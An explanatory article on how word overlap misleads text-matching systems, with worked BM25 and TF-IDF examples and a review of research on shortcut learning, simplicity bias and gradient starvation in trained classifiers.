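# Word overlap as a shortcut in text retrieval and question matching

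## How text-matching systems judge two questions alike

Text-matching systems compute a score for how well two pieces of text correspond. Search engines use such scores to find documents for a query, and question-and-answer sites use them to check whether someone has already asked a new visitor's question. Many of these systems rely heavily on shared words, which can mislead them. A system that only counted shared words would score "How old are you?" as closer to "How are you?", which differs by one word, than to "What is your age?", which asks the same thing in entirely different words. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2018) used these questions in *Learning Semantic Textual Similarity from Conversations* to motivate a training method based on the idea that two sentences probably mean much the same if people reply to them in the same way.

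### Matching, retrieval and re-ranking

Question matching is the task of deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Bogdanova, dos Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Semantically Equivalent Questions in Online User Forums*, took their definition of equivalence from the duplication policy of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Two questions are equivalent if the same answer would adequately serve both. Under this definition, questions can be equivalent even if they share few words. For example, on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, one person complained of being unable to download Skype or watch videos, and another asked how to install Windows software. Both posts can be answered by explaining that Windows program files do not run on Ubuntu without a compatibility layer.

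Paraphrase is a stricter relation, since one text must be able to replace the other without much change of meaning. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) give an example in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, a survey of neural search methods. "John sold the violin to Mary" is a paraphrase of "Mary bought the violin from John", but not of "Mary sold the violin to John", even though it contains exactly the same words as the latter. Context can loosen the relation. A traveller looking for a cheap hotel in New York can't use an answer about London, but one who has not yet picked a destination might accept an answer about Fiji to a question about Hawaii.

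A retrieval system takes a query and returns the best k texts from a large collection, in order. A re-ranker reorders a short list that an earlier stage has fetched. Forum search often uses both, with a keyword search fetching candidate questions and a second model sorting them by how likely each is to be a paraphrase of the new question.

Retrieval systems look for relevance rather than equivalence. A text is relevant if it addresses the need behind the query. The relation runs one way, so a long article can be relevant to a two-word query without the two meaning the same. Relevance is also a matter of opinion. Lin and colleagues cite an overlap of about 60% between different assessors' judgments as typical, with studies ranging from around 30% to over 70%. How far one can trust shared words depends on whether the system is judging relevance or equivalence. An encyclopaedia article on GDP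 would help a reader who asks "What is GDP?" and also one who asks "What is the significance of GDP?". But as *Unsupervised Question Duplicate and Related Questions Detection in e-learning platforms* (2023) points out, the two questions are not duplicates, because their correct answers differ. Linking both questions to the article is correct, but merging them produces a false match, which is a pair scored as equivalent or relevant although the two texts ask or say different things.

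### Measuring lexical overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of words, numbers or other tokens that two texts have in common, whatever the texts mean. A common way to measure it is the Jaccard coefficient. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words in both divided by the number of words in either. "How are you?" and "How old are you?" share three words out of four, which gives 0.75. "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" share none out of eight, which gives 0. A threshold anywhere between those values would accept the wrong pair and reject the right one.

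Other published examples behave similarly. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs with reordered words, starts from three phrases about flights. *A survey of Community Question Answering* (2017) gives a pair about Indian states. The questions about France come from *KARL* (2026), a paper on search agents trained by reinforcement learning. They appear in the instructions to a language model that removes duplicate questions.

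| Pair | Words shared / words in all | Jaccard | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How are you? / How old are you? | 3 / 4 | 0.75 | No |
| How old are you? / What is your age? | 0 / 8 | 0.00 | Yes |
| What is the capital of France? / What is the population of France? | 5 / 7 | 0.71 | No |
| What is the capital of France? / Which city is the capital of France? | 5 / 8 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Flights from New York to Florida / Flights from Florida to New York | 6 / 6 | 1.00 | No |
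| Flights from New York to Florida / Flights to Florida from NYC | 4 / 7 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Which state in India has the highest population? / What is the most populous state in India? | 4 / 12 | 0.33 | Yes |

The exact figures depend on how a program processes the text. If it reduces "are" and "is" to "be", the age pair shares one word and has an overlap of 1/7. If it discards very common words, nothing may be left of "How are you?". Bogdanova and colleagues computed the coefficient over runs of one to four consecutive words, which gives word order some weight. Even runs of one and two words lower the reversed flight's score from 1.00 to 0.57, but they also lower the true paraphrase's score from 0.57 to 0.33, so the wrong candidate still scores higher.

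These hand-picked pairs make word overlap look less reliable than it is. Quora Question Pairs is a public set of some 400,000 real question pairs, each labeled as same or different. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 pairs in it with exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases.

### How three kinds of system produce a score

A bag-of-words method represents a text by the words it contains and how often each occurs, ignoring their order. To compare two questions, it splits each into tokens, counts them, gives rarer words more weight, and adds up the contributions of the tokens they share. TF-IDF and BM25, the standard schemes of this kind, differ in how they set the weights. Without further processing, two questions with no tokens in common score zero, however close their meanings are, and reordering the words in a question doesn't change its score.

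A dense retriever replaces word counts with a learned vector, called an embedding. The retriever is usually a transformer, the type of neural network used in Google's 2018 model BERT and today's large language models. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, adjusts each list layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens, and then combines the results into one vector for the whole text. It processes the query separately in the same way, and the score is the dot product or cosine of the two vectors. Because a document's vector does not depend on the query, the system can compute it once, store it, and search millions of stored vectors quickly.

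Yang and colleagues built an early encoder of this sort, which averages the transformer's output over all positions in the sentence. They likened the result to a bag of words in which each word has already interacted with its context. Word order can influence the averaged vector, but the averaging does not guarantee that it will. Whether the vectors for "from New York" and "to New York" end up far apart depends on what training rewarded.

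A cross-encoder re-ranker reads both texts at once, as a single sequence: an opening marker, the query, a separator, the candidate, and another separator. Every query token can then interact with every candidate token inside the network, which outputs one number for the pair. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), another survey, describes cross-encoders as making finer-grained comparisons than the basic two-vector design allows. They are slow, however, because the network must run again for each pair. In figures that Lin and colleagues collected for MS MARCO, a Microsoft test collection of web passages and real search queries, BM25 took 13 milliseconds per query, and adding a BERT re-ranker raised that to 10,700. Cross-encoders are therefore normally given only a short list of candidates, and they can't recover a match that the earlier retrieval step missed.

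### What training on pairs does

BERT and similar models first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains them further on a smaller set of examples for a specific task. For question matching, these are pairs of questions that people have labelled as same or different. The model scores a pair, and the training procedure measures how far the score is from the label and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the gap. The labelled pairs are the only definition of "same" that the model gets.

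Dense retrievers usually learn through contrastive training, which moves a query's vector towards the vector of a right answer and away from those of wrong ones. Yang and colleagues trained on about 600 million comments and replies from Reddit. In a batch of 128 pairs, each comment had one right reply and 127 wrong ones taken from the other pairs. Training raised the comment's dot product with the right reply relative to its dot products with the wrong ones. Because the batches were random, most of the wrong replies were presumably about other subjects, and a model could reject them on topic alone.

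Hard negatives, which are wrong candidates chosen for their resemblance to the query, make the task more demanding. In the MS MARCO passage-ranking data, for instance, the non-relevant passages are a sample of BM25 results without a relevance mark. Because BM25 selects passages that share words with the query, overlap alone separates right from wrong much less well than it does with random passages. However, some of these passages may be good answers, since a missing mark may only mean that no assessor read the passage.

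### Measures of success

Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant texts that appear among the first k results, averaged over queries. Many tests label only one candidate per query as correct, called the gold item. Recall@k is then the share of queries whose gold item is among the first k results, and some papers call it Hit@k. Precision@1 is the share of queries whose top result is correct. nDCG@10 adds up the relevance grades of the first ten results, giving less weight to lower-ranked ones, and divides the total by the total for the best possible ordering.

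The choice of measure matters because a system can do well on one and poorly on another. When the BERT re-ranker reordered BM25's results on MS MARCO, the mean reciprocal rank (one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if none made the top ten) rose from 0.184 to 0.355. Recall@1000 stayed at 0.853 because a re-ranker can only reorder the passages BM25 retrieved, and BM25 had missed roughly one relevant passage in seven.

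Scores also depend on which wrong candidates the test includes. Yang and colleagues' encoder ranked the right reply first among 100 candidates 65.7% of the time and in the top ten 89.8% of the time. The other 99 candidates were random, so the result is little evidence of how well the encoder would handle distractors, wrong candidates that share much of the query's wording.

### Shortcuts, and two errors behind false matches

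A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental correlation in those data no longer holds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses data drawn differently from the training data, could show which rule it had learned. In question matching, the incidental correlation is between shared words and shared meaning. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*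 (2019) traces this correlation in Quora Question Pairs to how the dataset was built.

By this definition, TF-IDF and BM25 do not take shortcuts, because they count overlap by design and learn nothing from labels about which questions match. Only a trained model can learn overlap as a substitute for the rule its trainers intended. Users will not notice the difference. A word-counting method cannot distinguish "Can a bad person become good?" from "Can a good person become bad?", and Zhang and colleagues found that a BERT model fine-tuned on Quora's labels also classified them as paraphrases. The difference matters when fixing the system, since new training examples can change what BERT has learned but cannot make BM25 account for word order.

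One cause of false matches is a high score for two questions that use the same words but ask different things, such as "What is GDP?" and "What is the significance of GDP?", or "How are you?" and "How old are you?" When a system ranks candidates, this error can put a wrong candidate that shares the query's wording above a correct one that is worded differently.

The other error is to overlook a small change that alters the meaning, such as a different number, an added negation or a swapped word order. Because the two texts are otherwise almost identical, the score hardly changes. The problem gets worse as texts get longer. If two questions have n distinct words each and differ in exactly one, their Jaccard overlap is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for five words, 0.90 for twenty and 0.96 for fifty. A wrong year in a long question therefore barely lowers the score. The natural test is a minimal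 pair, two texts that differ in one small respect, so that any change in the score must come from that difference. Some cases, such as questions about the capital and the population of France, fit both descriptions. Comparison with a rival candidate exposes the first error, and comparison with an edited copy exposes the second.

Small changes in wording do not always change a question's meaning, though. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) gives rules for question pairs. Asking whether to do something to a dog before something else is different from asking whether to do it after, and asking what to worry about is different from asking what not to worry about. But reversing the two sides of a comparison does not change the question. "How does tea compare with coffee?" and "How does coffee compare with tea?" have the same answer, and a system that treated every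 reordering as a change of meaning would get that pair wrong.

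## What the TF-IDF and BM25 formulas reward

TF-IDF and BM25 scores are simple enough to calculate by hand, so a reader can work out exactly why a system that uses them ranks one question above another.

Suppose a pupil asks a tutoring site, "A train travels 240 km in 3 hours. What is its speed?" The site's collection includes "How fast does a cyclist go who covers 90 miles in 6 hours?", which has a different answer but is also solved by dividing distance by time. It also includes "A shop had 240 apples and threw away 3. How many are left?", which is solved by subtraction. The cyclist question would help the pupil, but both formulas rank the apple question higher.

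### Why rare words count for more

The weight that both formulas give to a shared word goes back to Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*. Indexers had thought of a specific term as one with a narrow meaning, as "tea" is narrower than "beverage". Spärck Jones proposed to measure specificity by use instead. In a test collection about information science, for instance, 199 of the 797 documents contained the stem "index-", so a match on it did little to narrow a search, however precise its meaning. The measure is now called inverse document frequency, or IDF, and its usual form is

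idf(t) = log(N / n),

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the term t. Spärck Jones used a whole-number version. In a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 of them had a weight of 2, and a term found in three had a weight of 7. On three test collections this weighting clearly beat a plain count of shared terms, and the gain was as large as any that researchers had obtained by other means, including carefully built thesauri.

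A rare shared word is better evidence than a common one because two texts are less likely to share it by chance. If 12 of 10,000 questions contain "240" and 600 contain "hours", a random question has a 0.12% chance of containing "240" and a 6% chance of containing "hours". The formulas use a logarithm so that word weights can be added. Robertson explains in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* that if words occur independently, the chance that a document contains two of them is the product of their separate chances, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms.

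### The two formulas

TF-IDF is a family of schemes that multiply IDF by some measure of term frequency, meaning how often the word occurs in the text. In a common version, the weight of term t in text D is

w(t, D) = tf(t, D) × ln(N / n),

where tf(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in D. The similarity of query Q and text D is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

cos(Q, D) = Σ w(t, Q) × w(t, D) / (‖Q‖ × ‖D‖).

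The sum runs over the words that Q and D share. ‖Q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of all the words in Q, and ‖D‖ is calculated the same way for D.

BM25 uses

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × (k1 + 1) × tf(t, D) / (k1 × L + tf(t, D)),

L = 1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl,

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

Here the sum runs over the words of the query, |D| is the number of words in D, avgdl is the average length of a text in the collection, and k1 and b are constants the system's designer chooses. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), which matches lines on shop receipts to product descriptions, uses this version with k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

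The constant k1 controls saturation, or how quickly repeated occurrences lose value. For a text of average length with k1 = 1.2, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96, and the factor always stays below 2.2. In the TF-IDF version above, ten occurrences count ten times as much as one.

The constant b controls the correction for length. With b = 0.75, a single occurrence of a word adds 0.71 times its IDF to the score in a text twice the average length, and 1.26 times its IDF in a text half the average length. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, give two reasons why a text might be long. If its author is wordy, the system should divide the counts by the length, but if the text covers more material, the system should leave the counts unchanged. A value of b between 0 and 1 is a compromise between full correction and none.

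BM25 has many versions, but the choice among them seems to matter little. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) compared eight of them on three collections of news articles and found no significant differences in the quality of the results.

### The probabilistic origin

BM25 comes from a theory about ranking documents by their probability of relevance. Robertson and Zaragoza's derivation uses Bayes' rule to turn that probability into a ratio: how likely the document's word counts would be if it were relevant, divided by how likely they would be if it were not. Nobody can estimate this ratio for whole documents. The theory therefore assumes that words occur independently of each other within the relevant documents, and also within the non-relevant ones. The ratio then splits into one factor per word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If one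 looks only at whether a word is present, its weight is

log [p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)],

where p is the share of relevant documents that contain the word and q is the share of non-relevant documents that do.

A search engine can estimate q from the whole collection, because nearly every document is irrelevant to any given query. It usually has no data on p, so the standard derivation sets p to 0.5 for every word. With a small correction to avoid infinite values, the result is log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), which is nearly the same as IDF. This form becomes negative for words found in more than half the documents, and the added 1 in the version above prevents that.

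Saturation has a looser justification. Under the theory, a document either is or isn't about the concept a word stands for, and repeated use of the word is evidence that it is. Repetition can at most make that certain, so its value as evidence must level off. BM25 uses a simple curve chosen because it has roughly the right shape.

Robertson and Zaragoza acknowledge that words are not independent, but say that similar models work well in other fields despite the same false assumption. In question matching, the assumption means that a shared "240" adds the same amount to the score whether the next word is "kilometres" or "apples".

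### The train, the cyclist and the apples

Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 questions, "240" appears in 12, "3" in 900 and "hours" in 600. Removing stop words (very common words such as "a", "is", "how" and "go") leaves seven words in each of the three questions. The query becomes "train, travels, 240, km, 3, hours, speed". If seven is also the average length, every word that occurs once contributes exactly its IDF.

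| Word shared with the query | Questions containing it | IDF | In the apples question | In the cyclist question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 12 | 6.68 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 900 | 2.41 | Yes | No |
| hours | 600 | 2.81 | No | Yes |
| BM25 score | | | 9.09 | 2.81 |

The question about apples scores much higher than the one about the cyclist, and it would even if "240" were not especially rare. With the other figures unchanged, "240" would have to occur in about two thirds of all the questions before the cyclist question scored higher.

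The TF-IDF cosine also needs frequencies for the words that the questions don't share, since these affect the lengths ‖Q‖ and ‖D‖. Assume that each of them, including "90" and "6", occurs in 100 questions and so has a weight of ln 100 = 4.61. The weights of "240", "3" and "hours" are 6.73, 2.41 and 2.81. The lengths are then 11.99 for the query, 12.53 for the apples and 11.63 for the cyclist, which gives

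apples: (6.73² + 2.41²) / (11.99 × 12.53) = 0.34,

cyclist: 2.81² / (11.99 × 11.63) = 0.06.

The gap is proportionally wider than with BM25 because cosine similarity multiplies a word's weight in the query by its weight in the candidate, so IDF is squared.

BM25's error comes from setting p to 0.5, which in effect assumes that half of the questions worth retrieving contain "240". That is a reasonable guess for "hours", since many speed problems mention hours. But a speed problem is presumably no more likely than any other question to contain "240", so p equals q, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1, and the correct weight is zero. The theory behind BM25 would give that weight if p were known, but p is unknown, so the formula uses 0.5 instead.

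### Replacing numbers with a placeholder

One obvious remedy is to replace every number with the same placeholder before counting. All three questions then contain the placeholder twice. If half of the 10,000 questions contain at least one number, the placeholder's IDF is ln 2, or 0.69. Its two occurrences in each candidate multiply this by 1.38. If the system also counts its two occurrences in the query as separate terms, as Robertson and Zaragoza suggest, the contribution doubles to 1.91. Both candidates receive that amount, and the question about the cyclist receives another 2.81 for "hours".

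| Method | Apples | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, numbers kept | 9.09 | 2.81 |
| TF-IDF cosine, numbers kept | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| BM25, numbers replaced | 1.91 | 4.72 |
| TF-IDF cosine, numbers replaced | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The order reverses under both methods. Programs differ in how they treat repeated query words. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) identified query-side weighting as a key under-documented detail when they reproduced the BM25 results for BRIGHT, a benchmark with long queries. This weighting doesn't affect the order here, because the two candidates contain the placeholder equally often.

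The correct result now depends entirely on the word "hours". If the cyclist had ridden for 40 minutes, the two candidates would tie at 1.91. The placeholder removes misleading evidence but does not help the system identify which problems require division.

Replacing numbers with a placeholder also removes evidence that matters. "Is blood pressure 130/100 high" and "is blood pressure 120/100 high" become the same text, so their cosine is 1 and they receive equal scores against any query. That may do little harm here, since doctors would usually call both readings high, but a question about 90/60 would become the same text too, and its answer is different. Some neural systems use numbered placeholders and restore the original figures afterwards. *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022) notes that such systems usually find numbers with hand-written rules, which often miss some. For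 example, a rule that looks for digits would replace the number in "3 hours" but not in "three hours".

### What no choice of weights can repair

One could correct the apples example by giving "240" a weight of zero. Other errors would remain under any set of weights.

A bag-of-words score ignores word order, so "A train travels 240 km in 3 hours" and "A train travels 3 km in 240 hours" tie for every query, although the first train goes at 80 km/h and the second at 0.0125 km/h. The score also can't reflect whether 240 is a distance or a time, because that depends on the word next to it, and the counts do not record which words were neighbours. Each word also has a single weight throughout the collection, so a rare number has the same weight in a product name, where it can be exactly the right evidence, as it does anywhere else.

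Synonyms cause the opposite problem. "Travels" corresponds to "covers", "km" to "miles" and "speed" to "fast", but none of these pairs adds to the cyclist question's score. A higher weight for "speed" would not help, because the cyclist question doesn't contain the word. A paraphrase that shares no words with the query ranks below any candidate that shares a single word with a positive weight. Researchers call this vocabulary mismatch. In Spärck Jones's figures from 1972, requests in the three test collections had between 5.3 and 6.9 terms on average, but the relevant documents that the searches retrieved matched only 1.8 to 3.6 of them.

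The classic response is query expansion, which adds related words to the query. If a user marks some results as relevant, the system can add words typical of those results. Without such feedback, it can treat the top five or ten results as relevant and take words from them. Robertson and Zaragoza report that this improves results on average but tends to fail on queries whose first results were poor. The train question is such a query, since the apples are at the top of the list and the system might add "shop" and "apples" to a question about speed.

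### How text processing shifts the problem

A program has to decide what counts as a word before it can count words. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024), a fast implementation of BM25, uses a common rule that keeps only tokens of two or more characters. This rule removes "3" and "6" from the example but keeps "240". The apples' score falls from 9.09 to 6.68, still far above the cyclist's 2.81, and the program can no longer distinguish a journey of 3 hours from one of 6.

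Stemming reduces words to a common root, so that "travels" matches "travelled". Lù found that it raised the average nDCG@10 score on the fifteen collections of BEIR, a set of retrieval tests, from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100. The largest gain, from 74.8 to 80.4, came on Quora's duplicate questions, where differences in word endings had evidently prevented many true matches from being found. On a collection of arguments, however, stemming lowered the score from 35.8 to 33.1. Stemming also can't connect "speed" with "fast", and it may merge words with different meanings, such as "universe" and "university".

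Stop-word lists remove words that already carry little weight, and in Lù's tests they changed the average by only 0.1. They can still cause errors in individual cases. Lucene's default English list includes "not", so a system that uses it treats "which foods should I eat" and "which foods should I not eat" as the same question. Removing frequent words more aggressively is worse. When Spärck Jones deleted the most frequent terms from the information science collection, the highest recall that searches could reach fell from 75% to 25%.

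N-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words treated as single terms, restore some word order. With pairs of words as terms, "240 km" no longer matches "240 apples", and the two train journeys can be told apart. But "3 hours" doesn't match "6 hours" either, so vocabulary mismatch gets worse. Combining pairs with the number placeholder works better for this example, because the query and the text about the cyclist then share the pair "[number] hours".

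Even so, different texts can contain exactly the same pairs. "Double a number, then add 3, then halve it, then subtract 5" has the same word pairs as "Double a number, then halve it, then add 3, then subtract 5". Starting from 10, the first gives 6.5 and the second gives 8.

### Retrieval axioms

In *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004) proposed six constraints that any reasonable retrieval formula should satisfy, however it is derived.

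| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| TFC1 | If two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of the query word scores higher. |
| TFC2 | Each further occurrence of the query word adds less than the one before. |
| TDC | If two documents are equally long and have the same total number of query-word occurrences, the one with more of the rarer word scores at least as high. |
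| LNC1 | Adding a word that is not in the query does not raise the score. |
| LNC2 | Joining a document to copies of itself does not lower the score. |
| TF-LNC | Adding occurrences of the query word raises the score, even though the document gets longer. |

They tested three leading formulas, including BM25, and none met all six constraints under all conditions. BM25's main fault was that it gave very common words a negative weight, so matching one lowered a document's score. Replacing the IDF part fixed this, and the repaired formula met every constraint except TDC, which it met only under certain conditions. In *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, Lv and Zhai (2011) added two constraints after finding that existing formulas penalised very long documents too heavily.

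All six constraints concern word counts, document lengths and the rarity of words. Fang and colleagues stress that they are necessary but not sufficient, so a formula could satisfy all six and still rank the apples question first. If the shop threw away 5 apples instead of 3, the apples question would share only "240" with the query, the cyclist question would share only "hours", and both would have seven words. Because "240" is rarer, TDC would even require the apples question to score at least as high as the cyclist question. TDC allows other measures of how informative a word is, so a designer could avoid this result by rating numbers low, but that would cause the problem already described for blood pressure.

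### How far the analysis reaches

Calculations like these can prove that a formula must fail on a particular pair of questions, or that no set of weights could separate two texts, but they don't measure how often people ask such questions. The frequencies in the train example are assumptions, and so is the shop that stocks 240 apples.

Word order may matter less in ordinary search than the proofs might suggest. Robertson and Zaragoza report that attempts to add information about word positions to BM25 and similar formulas have brought only small gains. They suspect that a person could judge the relevance of most documents even with the words scrambled, and that users add a clarifying word when a query would otherwise be ambiguous. They knew of no study that had tested this hypothesis about relevance. Deciding whether two questions mean the same thing is a stricter task than judging relevance,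 and a user who types a complete question may see no need to add a clarifying word.

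## Why trained models come to rely on word overlap

Unlike BM25, a trained model could in principle learn to compare meanings, but it often relies on shared words anyway. To explain this, researchers have studied which rule a network learns first and whether more training replaces it with a better one. Most of these studies used artificial data or pictures, where an experimenter can set exactly how well each feature predicts the label, so applying their results to text is partly an inference.

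### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a model could learn into four levels, based on which data each rule works on. The examples here apply their scheme to question matching.

| Kind of rule | Training pairs | New pairs of the same kind | Pairs of a different kind | Example: call two questions a match if... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Fails | Fails | Fails | both end in a question mark |
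| Overfitting | Works | Fails | Fails | the pair is on a memorised list of matches |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | they share most of their words |
| Intended | Works | Works | Works | the same answer would serve both |

Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test data. Any incidental correlation in the training data then also appears in the test data, so a high test score rules out overfitting but not reliance on a shortcut. An out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts whose correlations it breaks. With the stars and moons, a network could also have succeeded by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with randomised sizes would expose pixel counting, but a network that used location would still pass.

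### The definition in symbols

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, define a shortcut by comparing average losses, where a loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Let L_train be the average loss on data like the training data and L_shift the average loss on data from a different distribution. A rule s is a shortcut, compared with the intended rule r, if

L_train(s) ≈ L_train(r) and L_shift(s) ≫ L_shift(r).

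*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the features instead of the rule, splitting the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but after deployment it carries none.

The two definitions differ when meaning fully determines the label. Overlap then can't add any information, so it isn't spurious under the second definition. But a model could still learn to use overlap in place of meaning, which would be a shortcut under the first.

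### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each pair of questions. The overlap feature is +1 if the questions share most of their words and −1 if they don't. It agrees with the label y (+1 for a match, −1 for a non-match) in 90% of pairs. The meaning feature always has the same sign as the label, but the network can so far compute only a faint version of it, so its value is +0.1 or −0.1. The score is

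f = w_o × overlap + w_m × meaning,

and a positive score means a match. Both weights start at zero, and training reduces the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y × f)). With a learning rate of 1, each training step increases a weight by the average, over all pairs, of

y × feature × 1 / (1 + exp(y × f)).

The last factor starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks towards zero as the classifier gets a pair right more confidently.

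In the first step, the overlap weight increases by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, and the meaning weight increases by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The meaning feature has size 0.1, so meaning contributes only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score. The last column of the table gives the error rate when the correlation is reversed, so that overlap agrees with the label in only 10% of pairs.

| Training step | Size of overlap's contribution | Size of meaning's contribution | Errors on ordinary pairs | Errors after reversal |
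|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.03 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 10% | 90% |
| 500 | 1.67 | 0.82 | 10% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1.25 | 2.17 | 0% | 0% |

The meaning feature starts to outweigh overlap at around step 1,000. Until then, the classifier mislabels every pair where the two disagree. It takes this long because the meaning feature is weak. If its values were +1 and −1, its weight would grow by 0.5 in the first step, compared with 0.4 for overlap, and the classifier would make no errors from then on, even after reversal.

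Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed problems of this kind in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. If the incidental feature has size B and is right with probability p, the first training step changes its weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. They proved that, in simple cases like this one, its influence relative to that of the reliable feature then declines only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the influence remaining after 1,000 steps would not halve until step 1,000,000. They also tested image networks by duplicating the training pictures in which the incidental feature was right, until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks came to rely more on the incidental feature, even though the copies added no new information.

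With noisy data, a classifier may never stop relying on a shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a perfect feature, a shortcut ten times as strong that was right 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier got every training example right, but it scored below 40% on new examples when the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut where that worked and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Its accuracy on new examples was about 90% where the shortcut held and 30% where it failed, so it would have scored 84% on an ordinary test, where the shortcut is right as often as in training. A network could probably memorise exceptions in a similar way from the many details in long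 questions.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In one experiment, a feature that needed a single straight cut could predict the label at most 95% of the time. Each of the other features was perfectly predictive but arranged the two classes in seven alternating bands. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95% accuracy, and scrambling the simple feature reduced them to chance. The same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without the simple feature, which shows that they could learn the complex features but did not when the simple one was available.

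Later work has made the theory more precise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that earlier studies had no general definition of a feature, and gave one for networks with a single hidden layer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training.

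What happens afterwards is less clear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone. It shows that an incidental linear feature competes with this signal during training and eventually suppresses it. If this also happens in larger networks, it is a problem for repair methods that assume a network has learned both features but relies on the wrong one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also finds that shortcuts have an early advantage, but concludes that the randomness of training on small batches favours the core features in the end. Developers normally train text models on small batches, so the two results suggest opposite outcomes for question matching.

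Word overlap is not obviously simple in this sense. A dense retriever scores a pair of texts by the dot product of their vectors, which rises with whatever the vectors have in common, so overlap should be easy for it to use. A cross-encoder has to compare tokens in different parts of its input, which a single linear boundary can't do. Overlap is probably still easy for it to use, because a transformer's attention mechanism is built to relate tokens to each other.

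### Gradient starvation

Once a model gets most training examples right, those examples contribute little to further learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In the two-feature classifier, the overlap weight would settle at 2.2 if overlap were the only feature. At that point the last factor in the update is 0.1 for the 90% of pairs that overlap gets right and 0.9 for the rest, an average of 0.18. The factor was 0.5 at the start, so the meaning weight now grows at about a third of its original speed.

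*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network when two features are linked in the training data and one is stronger. In one of its examples, a network sorts points on a plane into two classes. When only a curve could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

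Starvation can also help when the strongest feature is as reliable in use as it was in training, because ignoring weaker features keeps the model from overfitting to them. This could be useful in ordinary search, where shared words often indicate relevance.

Puli and colleagues traced the problem to the logistic loss. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins (how far each example's score is on the right side of the boundary). In their data, a classifier that combined the shortcut with noise could reach large margins with smaller weights than one that used the perfect feature. They proved that a classifier with the same margin on every example would use only the perfect feature. Because the data and labels are the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the training objective matters, at least for linear models.

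### Predictive features and available features

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but had a stronger signal. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more than shallower ones.

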